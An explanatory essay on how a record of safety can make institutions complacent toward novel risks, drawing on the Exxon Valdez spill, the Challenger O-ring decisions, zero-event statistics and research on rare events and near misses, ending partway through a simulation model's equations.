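# Why past success at managing technological change can make institutions worse at novel risks

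## What does it mean for past success to make an institution worse?

Researchers who study risk and organisations have long argued that doing well can make an institution worse at its job. A safety regulator that goes for years without an accident may come to think the danger is small, spend less on watching for it, or keep using methods that suited an older problem. The argument matters most when a new danger is unlike those the institution has handled before. Governments now face this problem in deciding whether existing agencies can cope with advanced artificial intelligence. But the argument is easy to state too loosely, because almost every disaster follows a period without one and so can look like an example of it.

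### The Exxon Valdez

Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The sociologist William Freudenburg (1992) pointed out in *Nothing Recedes Like Success* that little in the port's history would have worried anyone the evening before. More than 8,000 tankers had gone in and out of Valdez over more than a decade without a catastrophe. The reef was on the charts, a flashing red light marked it, and sailors had known about it for two centuries. The ship was one of Exxon's newest and best equipped.

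Freudenburg suggested that the good years had helped to cause the wreck. The captain had gone to his cabin and left a third mate in charge. Ashore, the Coast Guard staff on duty were not watching even the weaker radar that earlier cuts had left them. Freudenburg set this beside a list of decisions that he took from a newspaper investigation of April 1989:

- In 1976 the Coast Guard and Alyeska, the oil companies' consortium that ran the pipeline, rejected a state study that forecast tanker accidents and urged double hulls and tug escorts beyond Bligh Reef.
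- In 1978 the Coast Guard shortened the distance over which local pilots had to guide departing tankers.
- In 1982 Alyeska disbanded its emergency response team.
- From 1984 the Coast Guard cut its radar staff at Valdez from 60 to 36, lowered the radar's power and shortened the distance over which staff had to track ships.
- In 1986 oil prices crashed, Alaska cut its budget, and the state agency that supervised Alyeska went down to a four-day week.

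The responders were also unprepared for the spill. Alyeska's barge took nearly fifteen hours to reach the tanker. Crews stopped skimming on the first evening because they had nowhere left to put the oil. By then they had collected 210 barrels, less than 0.1 per cent of the spill, according to the final report of the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), a panel that the state legislature set up to investigate. The Coast Guard did very well at the work it knew. It protected the crew and helped Exxon pump oil off the ship and later free it from the reef. But the commission judged the Coast Guard "utterly incapable" of containing oil.

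The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) reached much the same conclusion as Freudenburg in its executive summary: "Success bred complacency; complacency bred neglect". The dates in the list only partly support this. The Coast Guard and Alyeska turned down the state's warning a year before tankers began to run from Valdez in 1977, when there was no record to be complacent about. The Coast Guard then cut back the pilots' work after about a year of traffic. Only the changes of the 1980s came after a run of quiet years, and the price of oil explains one of those changes. Freudenburg claimed only that it was "entirely possible" that the wreck would not have happened without complacency.

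### The claim and its terms

The claim is that a record of success makes an institution less able to detect, prevent or respond to a novel risk than it would be without that record.

Past success makes an institution worse if the same institution would have handled new risks better with a poorer record. Comparing a good institution with a bad one can't show this, because an agency with a good record may be better at everything, including handling new dangers. For Valdez, we would need to know what the Coast Guard would have done in 1984 if a tanker had hit the reef and spilled a moderate amount of oil in, say, 1981. If it would have kept all 60 of its radar staff, the years without such an accident did harm. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers instead compare the same institution before and after an accident, compare similar institutions with different records, or look for documents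 in which officials cited the record as a reason for their decisions.

Success also brings skill, money and public trust, which can help with new dangers as well as old ones. So past success makes an institution worse only if its harms outweigh these benefits. An agency that learned a great deal from ten safe years but also grew a little careless may still be better prepared overall.

An *institution* here is an organisation, or a group of organisations and the rules that bind them, whose job includes keeping some danger under control. The term covers more than regulators. In *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2014) treats everyone who helps manage a risk as part of one regulatory system. At Valdez there were failures throughout that system, by the Coast Guard, Alaska's environmental agency, Alyeska and Exxon.

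An institution has a *success* when something it did kept harm away, and a *clean record* when it operates without a disaster for whatever reason. The history of Valdez shows how easily the two are confused. According to Walter Parker, who led Alaska's work on tanker safety in the 1970s and later chaired the Alaska Oil Spill Commission, the original state-led oversight worked for its first two years. Its rules required ships to slow down for ice and stay in their lanes. Then the oil industry went to court and stopped the state from enforcing the rules, after which shippers stopped following them and the Coast Guard stopped insisting on them. No disaster came for about another ten years. By these definitions, the first two years were a success and the rest were only a clean record, but the two periods look the same in a count of safe voyages.

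A *novel risk* is a danger whose causes or scale differ from those on which an institution's rules, data and experience are based. Novelty comes in degrees, and the Exxon Valdez spill was only partly novel. Its cause was familiar, since the Torrey Canyon had run aground off England in 1967 after its captain left the traffic lanes to save time. But the spill was far larger than the people at Valdez had the equipment or experience to handle. The response is therefore evidence of how institutions handle a novel risk, while the wreck itself is better evidence of how they lose control of a familiar one.

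### Three forms of the claim

Past success could make an institution worse in three ways, which may need different remedies. Good statistical advice might correct a mistaken belief about a danger, but it would not bring back a disbanded response team.

Officials may take a lack of disasters as proof that the danger is small, or that their own methods have made it small. An institution can make this mistaken inference without cutting any posts. Even the Alaska Oil Spill Commission came close to it when it wrote that 8,700 safe transits "gave little reason to fear impending disaster". Its own consultants expected a wreck of this kind only about once in 11,600 transits, so 8,700 transits without one were unremarkable.

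Institutions may also relax their checks, gradually giving them less money, staff and attention while things are quiet. Freudenburg called this the atrophy of vigilance. It can happen without any mistaken belief. A manager who knows that tankers can hit rocks may still cut the spill team because the budget is tight and nobody will miss the team this year. The end of Alyeska's response team and the thinning of the radar watch both look like examples, though we can't tell from the cuts alone what the people who made them were thinking.

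In the remaining form of the claim, staff are as alert as ever and have enough money, but their skills no longer fit the problem. The sociologist Lee Clarke, whom Freudenburg quotes at length, argued that organisations exist partly to turn decisions into routines, and that the routines that make them good at some tasks make them bad at others. His example was Exxon, which was prepared to explore the Arctic and exert political influence but much less prepared for a crisis. At least five contingency plans were in force when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and all of them assumed that the organisations involved, some of them rivals, would divide up the work efficiently almost at once. In the first days, the most effective work came from local fishermen, who had no such plans. They found floating barriers in Norway, had them sent to Alaska and used them to protect the fish hatcheries.

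Clarke's point is about specialisation, and blaming success requires a further step. A young oil company with no track record would have had no barriers either. For this form of the claim to hold, doing well at the old task must have led the institution to put less effort into learning the new one, or to see the new one as a version of the old.

### Failures that do not count

Institutions with good records often suffer disasters for reasons unrelated to those records. Black examined five "regulatory disasters", her term for catastrophes caused at least partly by the design or operation of the regulatory system meant to prevent them. Her cases help show which disasters fall outside the claim that past success makes institutions worse.

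An institution that fails through bad luck has not necessarily been made worse by past success. In 2005 a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England. The circumstances that let the vapour escape were predictable, but the explosion produced far higher pressures than anyone would normally have expected, and investigators finished their work without being able to explain why. The regulators had other faults, such as poor cooperation between the two agencies in charge. But even if they had been humbler, they would not have known about an effect that experts did not yet understand.

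A shortage of money counts as an effect of past success only if the success caused the shortage. When the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand exploded in 2010 and killed 29 people, the whole country had two mining inspectors, because the government had cut the inspectorate's funding and merged it into a larger department. They could not get round the mines, which is a different problem from overconfidence. Alaska's four-day week followed a fall in the price of oil, so it has no bearing on the effects of success. But if a legislature cuts a safety budget because nothing has gone wrong lately, the clean record has caused the shortage. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission thought this was the usual pattern, and observed that appropriations tended to decline between disasters.

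The claim also does not cover dangers that somebody knowingly accepts. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling in the United States when the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven people in 2010. According to Black, the agency tried more than once to bring in stronger safety requirements, and industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked them. An agency that asks for tougher rules and does not get them has not underrated the danger, whatever its other faults. The boundary is hard to draw in practice, because people who live beside an accepted danger for long enough may stop believing in it, and then they no longer accept it knowingly.

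### Rival explanations

Some failures will seem to fit the claim and still have another cause. Three rival explanations come up again and again.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Freudenburg noted that officials often move to better-paid jobs in the firms they regulate and spend much of their working time with those firms. If capture is the cause, regulators should drop the rules that cost the industry money and keep the ones that don't, and their private papers may show that they understand the danger. Overconfident officials will also loosen checks that the industry never asked them to touch. The Valdez case shows signs of both. Lax enforcement of the rules on ice and wind saved the shippers time, and Alaska Oil Spill Commission members blamed the government for giving way to industry pressure step by step. Capture is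 a weaker explanation for the cuts in radar staff, which saved the Coast Guard money but brought Exxon little benefit.

*Ideology or incentives* can lead officials to weaken oversight, either because they think regulation is bad in itself or because their pay, budgets or careers reward something other than safety. Black notes that officials' pay at the Minerals Management Service depended partly on how fast they issued licences. Timing and breadth are the best evidence for telling this apart from overconfidence. If ideology is the cause, oversight should loosen after a change of government, in fields with good and bad records alike. Loosening caused by a clean record should build up over quiet years in the field that has been quiet, and oversight should tighten again after an accident. Some of the Alaskan evidence points towards politics. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission dated a "dramatic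 decline in vigilance" from 1981, when a new federal administration took office. In 1986 the Coast Guard relaxed its pilotage rules again because, according to Time's *Exxon Valdez*, it expected Congress to ease them soon.

These causes can also work together. An industry that wants fewer rules will cite the clean record as its best argument. Anyone who then blames overconfidence has to show that the same lobbying would have failed without that record.

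People tend to see an event as foreseeable once it has happened, and this *hindsight* can lead investigators to describe ordinary decisions as complacent. Freudenburg, the newspaper reporters and the commission all wrote after the wreck, so evidence from before it carries the most weight. On the evening of 23 March 1989, Alyeska held its annual safety awards banquet in Valdez. Elsewhere in town, about thirty residents met to discuss the effects of oil on their community. Riki Ott, a biologist and board member of a local fishermen's association, told them by telephone that a major spill was "not a matter of what if, but when". The Alaska Oil Spill Commission recorded that the ship struck the reef a little over an hour later.

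Her warning and the state's 1976 study show that people could have known about the risk, but hindsight could still easily distort our judgment of the case. Other ports presumably had critics too, and a warning about an accident that never happens does not lead to a commission of inquiry. Researchers would need to count those false alarms to tell foresight from a lucky guess. They would also need to know about ports that cut their radar staff in the same years and never had a wreck, to tell complacency from normal practice.

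## How much does a clean record say about a disaster that has not happened yet?

A clean record is evidence that a danger is small. The strength of that evidence depends on how many trials the record contains and how closely they resemble the next one. The 8,000 safe tanker passages at Valdez were good evidence that the port was not very dangerous, but they were too few to show whether it was fairly dangerous or safe. For a novel risk, there may be almost no relevant trials.

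### The rule of three

Suppose every passage has the same small chance p of ending in a wreck, and no passage affects any other. The chance that one passage goes safely is 1 − p, and the chance that n passages in a row go safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. So we can look for the value of p at which a run as long as the real one would come up only 5 per cent of the time:

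(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

According to the rule of three, after n trials without an event, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 patients are too few to show it.

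For 8,000 tanker passages, the upper bound on the risk is 3/8,000, or about 1 in 2,700 per passage. Roughly 700 tankers left Valdez each year, so the clean record was compatible with a risk as high as one wreck about every four years. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of risk.

| Risk per passage | Average time between wrecks | Chance of 8,000 passages without a wreck |
|---|---|---|
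| 1 in 1,000 | 17 months | 0.03% |
| 1 in 2,700 | 4 years | 5% |
| 1 in 11,600 | 17 years | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 140 years | 92% |

The third row uses the risk that the Alaska Oil Spill Commission's consultants estimated. If they were right, the port had an even chance of reaching 8,000 passages without a wreck. The port in the last row, which is a hundred times safer than the one in the first, would very probably have had a clean record, so the record favours the last row over the third by less than two to one. It is strong evidence only against the high risks at the top of the table.

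The number 8,000 also sounds more impressive than it is, because the bound measured in years depends only on the length of the record and is a third of it. Twelve clean years are compatible with a wreck every four years, whether 700 tankers sail each year or 70.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does a similar calculation for tests in which people try to make an AI system produce harmful output. It compares two possible rates of harm, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still give the higher rate a 44 per cent chance after 520 clean trials. A single harmful output would have raised that chance to 61 per cent. At rates of around 1 in 100, though, 520 clean trials would be surprising, and they would be stronger evidence than one failure.

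Some statisticians also criticize the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that its pessimism adds up when people combine several bounds. If a port keeps separate records for ten kinds of accident and has had none of them in 8,000 passages, the rule gives each kind a bound of 1 in 2,700, and the ten bounds add up to 1 in 270. But the port has also had 8,000 passages without an accident of any kind, so applying the rule once to the total still gives 1 in 2,700.

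*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the broader objection that a cautious-looking bound can lead to bad decisions later. It argues that analysts should start with an estimate based on everything else they know about the danger, then adjust it using the record. Suppose an official in early 1989 already had the consultants' figure of 1 in 11,600. If that figure rested on evidence equivalent to one wreck in 11,600 passages, adding 8,000 clean passages would lower it to 1 in 19,600. If it rested on evidence equivalent to ten wrecks in 116,000 passages, the same addition would lower it only to 1 in 12,400. So a dozen good years could have justified cutting the estimate by two-fifths or hardly at all, depending on how much was known beforehand.

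### When the next trial is different

The derivation supposed that passages are independent and equally risky. Real passages are neither.

Ships of the same design may share a flaw. If a weld tends to crack in its fifteenth winter, thousands of passages by younger ships could not have revealed this flaw. Many copies of the same software raise the same difficulty. In such cases, a long record may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

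Risk also varies from one trial to the next. Freudenburg noted that accidents are more likely in the five hours after midnight than in the five hours before. The calculation still holds if the mix of day and night passages stays the same. But at Valdez, conditions changed because the Coast Guard cut back its radar watch from 1984 on. If only the passages since then count, the record shrinks to five years at most, or about 3,500 tankers. The bound rises to about 1 in 1,200, which is consistent with a wreck as often as every 20 months.

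Freudenburg thought risk analysts routinely made this mistake by assuming that the policies in force at the time of their analysis would last. His example was Nevada's independent research on a proposed nuclear waste site. Congress halved the funding that the state and the Department of Energy had agreed on for one year, then cut the reduced amount by roughly 90 per cent for the next. An estimate of the site's safety that relied on the state's scrutiny would have been out of date within two years.

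An increase in scale can bring a disaster sooner even if each trial is as safe as before. With a risk of 1 in 11,600 per passage, a port with 700 passages a year will average 17 years between wrecks, and a port with 7,000 will average 20 months. Scale also affects how bad the disaster is, which the rule of three does not measure. Eight thousand safe trips by small coastal vessels would not show how much oil a supertanker can spill.

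A clean record can also become a poor guide to risk when new people use the technology. The surgeon with 100 successes may have operated only on fit young patients. Once other hospitals offer the operation to frail 80-year-olds, or less experienced surgeons take it up, the 3 per cent bound no longer applies.

For a novel risk, all of these things may change at once, and the number of relevant trials can fall close to zero. The shortcut 3/n is then no longer accurate, but the original equation still gives an exact upper bound on the risk per trial, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 26 per cent after ten clean trials and 63 per cent after three. With no trials, the record is compatible with any risk. Engineers may still know a good deal about a new machine from theory and from tests of its parts, but an institution that relies on its record will not have that knowledge.

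### Which trials belong in the record?

People who expect society to cope with a new technology often argue that it has adapted to every past one, and governments use such historical analogies when they discuss AI. This argument treats the history of technology as a clean record, so the same arithmetic applies. If we list twenty major technologies, from the printing press to the internet, and grant that society absorbed all of them, the upper bound on the chance that the next one will do serious lasting harm is 14 per cent. A regulator would not license a power station with a bound that high.

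Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and burning coal and oil has warmed the climate. To call the record clean, we have to assume that such harms are part of adapting to technologies like cars and steam engines.

The twenty cases may also not be trials of the same thing, since a printing press, a vaccine and a nuclear reactor can go wrong in different ways and at different speeds. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own record, and the statistics alone can't show which class to use. Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, tankers leaving Valdez had a clean record, but tankers in general did not, since the Torrey Canyon and others had already been wrecked. Advanced AI could belong with new technologies in general, with software, or with technologies that could do damage on a world scale.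 The first class has many members, most of them reassuring, while the last has very few, including nuclear weapons.

A broader reference class includes more past cases, but they are less like the new risk. There is no formula for how much similarity to give up for more data.

The best reply is that a broad base rate is still better than no evidence. People have often said that the latest technology was unlike any before it. Sometimes they were right, and the ruin that critics forecast still did not come. Someone who discards the whole record whenever a technology looks new will be wrong more often than someone who starts from it. The advice to use all available information supports starting from the record, because the history of technology is part of that information.

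It supports the reply only as a starting point, though. People following the same advice must also consider what they know about the new danger, including test results, small accidents and the views of those who build it. And a base rate drawn from twenty cases is often too weak to support the conclusions people want to draw from it. It gives good reason to doubt someone who is sure of catastrophe, but it can't rule out a risk of 5 per cent, which would be enough to justify expensive precautions if the harm were large and lasting.

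A clean record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can observe it. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, notes that until the day we die, our experience suggests "that we are immortal". If a disaster would have killed everyone who might record it, people will find a clean record whether the risk was high or low, so the record can't help them tell which it was. By this argument, the fact that humanity has survived all its technologies so far is no evidence that the risks were low. One can reply that humanity was more likely to survive if they were low, so its survival is ordinary evidence that they were.

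This extreme form of survivorship bias doesn't apply to oil spills because they, like most disasters, leave witnesses. A milder form affects comparisons between institutions. The United States government broke up the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, so anyone judging regulators by the agencies that exist today would leave that agency out. Companies that go bankrupt after an accident also drop out of the sample.

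### How people learn about rare events

This arithmetic is easy, but people who learn about a danger from their own experience seldom do it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on gambling. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read each gamble's payoffs and odds. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble. Each press showed a payoff drawn at random from that button's gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

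One of the six problems closely resembles a decision about safety. The students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by pressing buttons. All twelve button-pressers who had met the big loss less often than its true odds implied gambled, but only six of the thirteen who had met it at least as often as expected did.

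The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems, and in each problem the difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. The main reason was that the students stopped early. They typically pressed 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a loss has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. On average, 78 per cent of students saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. Students also seemed to give more weight to their later draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

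The effect holds in a much larger body of evidence, but it is smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between choices made after reading about a gamble and choices made after sampling it was 9.7 percentage points. When people chose between a certain outcome and a risky one, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap was close to zero on one of the two measures. The 20-point figure fits safety decisions better, because a spill team is a certain cost and doing without one is a gamble.

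Psychologists have disagreed about whether this is a bias or just bad luck in sampling. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that people had not seen enough rare events, and Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, looked for an effect beyond sampling error. The meta-analysis partly supports both sides. Small samples were the biggest cause of the gap, and in 36 per cent of trials people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But a gap remained in cases with almost no sampling error. If small samples were the whole problem, a regulator could solve it by giving its staff accident data from other ports and countries, but that will not be enough if people also discount rare events they have seen.

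Experience does not always mislead, however. Hertwig and colleagues opened their paper with the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors who have vaccinated many children and rarely seen a seizure worry less than parents who read this figure, and most people would say the doctors are right to. The students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, so an official who knows a danger only from reports may overrate it.

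### Near misses

People could learn more from a clean record if they also counted near misses, but they tend to treat near misses as successes. A port with no wrecks but fifty narrow escapes is probably more dangerous than a port with neither.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and very differently after a failure. In further studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So the extra risk-taking does not look like a sensible inference from one more safe outcome,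 because that inference would have changed the estimate.

How people respond to a near miss depends on what kind it was. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people considered how to respond to an approaching hurricane. Those who had heard about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing. A near miss with obvious signs of damage did not have this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) similarly distinguishes disasters that almost happened, which can make people more careful, from disasters that could have happened but did not, which can make them bolder.

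These studies asked people what they would do in imagined situations. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) used real money and got a different result. Its 160 participants could buy or sell insurance against a loss on a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost them 18 units of the experiment's currency. A near miss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the losing one. When participants valued the insurance individually, near misses made no significant difference. When they traded with each other, buyers became more cautious after a near miss, offering 0.256 units more on an average bid of about 2.2. AIHA therefore goes too far in calling the research on near misses "unequivocal".

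Unlike with most real dangers, everyone knew the wheel's odds, so a near miss contained no information about them. An official who watches a tanker drift out of its lane does not know the odds, and has to decide whether the incident shows a weak system or a strong one. Field evidence is closer to the official's situation. Heinrich and colleagues cite a survey by Howard Kunreuther and others (1978), in which people who had escaped flood damage by luck let their insurance lapse.

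All of these experiments tested individuals, and an institution could do better than its members if it collected reports of near misses and had someone analyse them. It could also do worse, because information gets lost on its way up a hierarchy. Freudenburg supposed that the correlation between what an employee knows about a problem and what the employee's supervisor knows is 0.7, which he considered generous. If the same is true at each step up, the correlation falls below 0.5 after two steps and to about 0.08 after seven. He expected bad news to fare worse still, since people dislike delivering it. Nobody is obliged to notice a near miss, whereas news of a wreck reaches the head of the agency the same night. The people who set the budget may therefore see a cleaner record than the people on the radar watch do.

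## How does a good record lead regulators to relax?

Experiments with gambles show how one person comes to discount a rare danger, but years without accidents also affect an organisation's budget and habits. Freudenburg gave three reasons to expect "atrophy of vigilance" even in organisations that take safety seriously: people get bored, managers cut safety work that seems to produce nothing, and routine replaces the original purpose.

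### Why vigilance fades

Freudenburg supposed that after the Titanic sank, ships' crews were more alert on at least their first trips through icy waters, but nobody stays that alert forever. Technology can make the problem worse, because engineers often respond to human error by automating a task and leaving people to watch the machine. It is hard to stay attentive in such a job, which people describe as 99 per cent boredom and 1 per cent terror. Research on aircraft carriers, whose crews are unusually good at avoiding errors, suggested to Freudenburg that people do better when the work forces them to concentrate, even if it is tense. He admitted that such research was limited, and he had no measurements of how fast alertness declines.

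Organisations that need to save money protect what they see as their core work, and safety is seldom part of it. Freudenburg noticed that companies usually mention safety second when they state their goals, as when a company aims to produce energy "while" protecting the environment. Safety staff also seldom become company presidents, who tend to come from sales, production, law or accounting. Even regulators whose core work is safety can be vulnerable to cuts, because the legislature that funds them has many other things to pay for, and an agency like the Coast Guard has several jobs besides watching tankers.

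These cuts are hard to resist because a day when radar prevents a wreck looks the same as a lucky day at a port with no radar. Suppose 700 tankers a year leave a port and each has a 1 in 11,600 chance of a wreck, the consultants' estimate for Valdez. The port has an 83 per cent chance of going three years without a wreck. If a budget cut doubles the risk, the chance is still 70 per cent. So the manager who made the cut will probably be able to point to three years without a wreck, as well as the savings. A colleague who opposed it can't show that anything has got worse, though the average time between wrecks has fallen from 17 years to about 8.

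Near misses could show that precautions are inadequate, but managers may conclude from them that the precautions worked. Freudenburg suggested that organisations therefore tend to keep cutting precautions until an accident shows they have gone too far.

Relaxing precautions after a good record can be reasonable. Some precautions are unnecessary, and a factory can find out which by cutting back on them and tracking minor injuries. This works when accidents are frequent and small. With a danger like a supertanker spill, the first clear sign of having cut too much may be the spill itself.

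Freudenburg's remaining mechanism is goal displacement, where staff come to treat the means as the end. Staff in a department that exists to prevent pollution begin to care more about its budget or its new equipment. Supervisors count the regulations the department has issued, because they can't easily measure how much safer the power plants are. A clean record contributes less to this mechanism than to the other two. Offices drift towards paperwork whatever their results, and a clean record only means there is no shock that might reverse the drift.

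### Normalisation of deviance

Vigilance can also fade while people are working hard on the danger. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch decisions in a 1996 book, which popularised her term "normalisation of deviance", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The term means coming to accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused an accident. NASA, the American space agency, largely supervised its own safety, so the case shows how an organisation relaxes its checks on itself.

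Each booster was a stack of steel segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and another pair sealed the joint with the nozzle. The second ring in each pair was a backup, and a layer of putty was meant to keep hot gas away from both. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported how the gas had reached them.

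| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded first rings in two joints | Accepted some erosion, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
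| January 1985 | Soot had passed first rings, and heat had reached a second ring for the first time | Judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring at a nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had lost 0.032 | Put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

Vaughan told Retro Report, in *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". In 1981 any O-ring erosion was a surprise. By 1984 NASA accepted erosion up to a calculated limit, and in 1985 it kept flying the shuttle even though the damage went well past that limit.

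Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why this seemed sensible to the people doing it. After a flight with damage came flights with less damage or none, which persuaded engineers that they had understood the fault and fixed it. After November 1981, for example, they found no more erosion in the joints between segments for over two years. Other warnings came in unusual circumstances that nobody expected to recur, such as the January 1985 launch, which took place in what Thiokol described as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. When damage appeared on nearly every flight, its regularity made it seem normal. Each safe landing strengthened the belief that the rings did not threaten the shuttle.

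One of NASA's safety checks was adding to the damage. Before each launch, technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joints, and in 1984 they raised the pressure of this test to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in a joint between segments, but more than half of the flights after the change did. Managers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because it tested more reliably whether the rings were sealing.

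The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, was harsher than Vaughan. NASA officials had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded a ring only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because its engineers designed it not to crack. He compared relying on earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

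He found the same slippage in the shuttle's main engines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure when it certified engines. NASA started with similar rules but later counted only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Vaughan rejected the roulette comparison. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, because engineering analysis as well as the run of successes had convinced people that the shuttle was safe. She and Feynman both describe people who had persuaded themselves, but Feynman thought their arguments were bad. The way managers handled the temperature data supports him. By June 1985 Thiokol had found in bench tests that a ring stayed in contact with moving metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F,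 and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights that had suffered ring damage, and saw no pattern. The full record showed damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F.

Twenty-four safe flights were also weak evidence about the shuttle as a whole. At 95 per cent confidence, they ruled out only a risk above about 12 per cent per flight. According to Feynman, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

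The good record was not the only cause of the disaster. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre had called the joint's design unacceptable between 1977 and 1979, before any shuttle flew. Vaughan also stresses that NASA was under pressure to launch on schedule, because doing so helped it secure its yearly funding from Congress, and that senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information. NASA still cared about safety, and it stopped flights to repair faults that it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. The safe landings were part of the reason it did not do the same for the rings.

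Goal displacement also played a part. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told the presidential commission that a director at Marshall wanted long-standing problems closed. When the chairman pressed him on why he would close it then, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. NASA's managers later called that entry an error.

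The presidential commission found that NASA's extensive Apollo-era safety programme had become ineffective by 1986, and Vaughan adds that the agency cut its safety workforce even as it launched more often. After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters, but the safety offices at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry because insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Earlier flights had also shed foam, and NASA had come to accept it much as it had accepted the eroded O-rings.

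The seventeen years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents fit Freudenburg's expectation that vigilance recovers after a disaster and then declines again. But Vaughan argues that budget decisions by the White House and Congress also undid some of the reforms made after Challenger, and that it is impossible to know how much forgetting contributed.

### The confidence trap, loop by loop

*The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (Bhardwaj and Akkermans, 2024) uses a computer simulation of a regulator and an operator to study a process similar to those Freudenburg and Vaughan described. The operator is a company that runs something dangerous, such as an airline or a chemical plant. In a confidence trap, the absence of disasters raises the regulator's trust in the operator and weakens oversight until a disaster occurs.

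*Supplement S1*, the model's documentation, gives the equations for its five feedback loops. Time runs in months, and most quantities lie between 0 and 1. The equations below use the model's standard values for its constants, many of which are 1. Several quantities move toward a target with a delay. For example, a quantity with a 24-month delay closes 1/24 of the remaining gap each month.

**Learning.** A new machine breaks down often, and its operators learn from each breakdown. If S is the effectiveness of the safety guidelines, the rate of common failures is

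F = 1 − S

F starts at about 0.27. It drops quickly at first and then more slowly, because there are fewer failures left to learn from.

**Cooperation.** The regulator's perceived risk, R, starts high at 0.8 and follows the failure rate:

monthly change in R = (F − R) / 24

Trust in the operator, T, rises as perceived risk falls, and cooperation rises in proportion to trust:

monthly change in T = ((1 − R) − T) / 12

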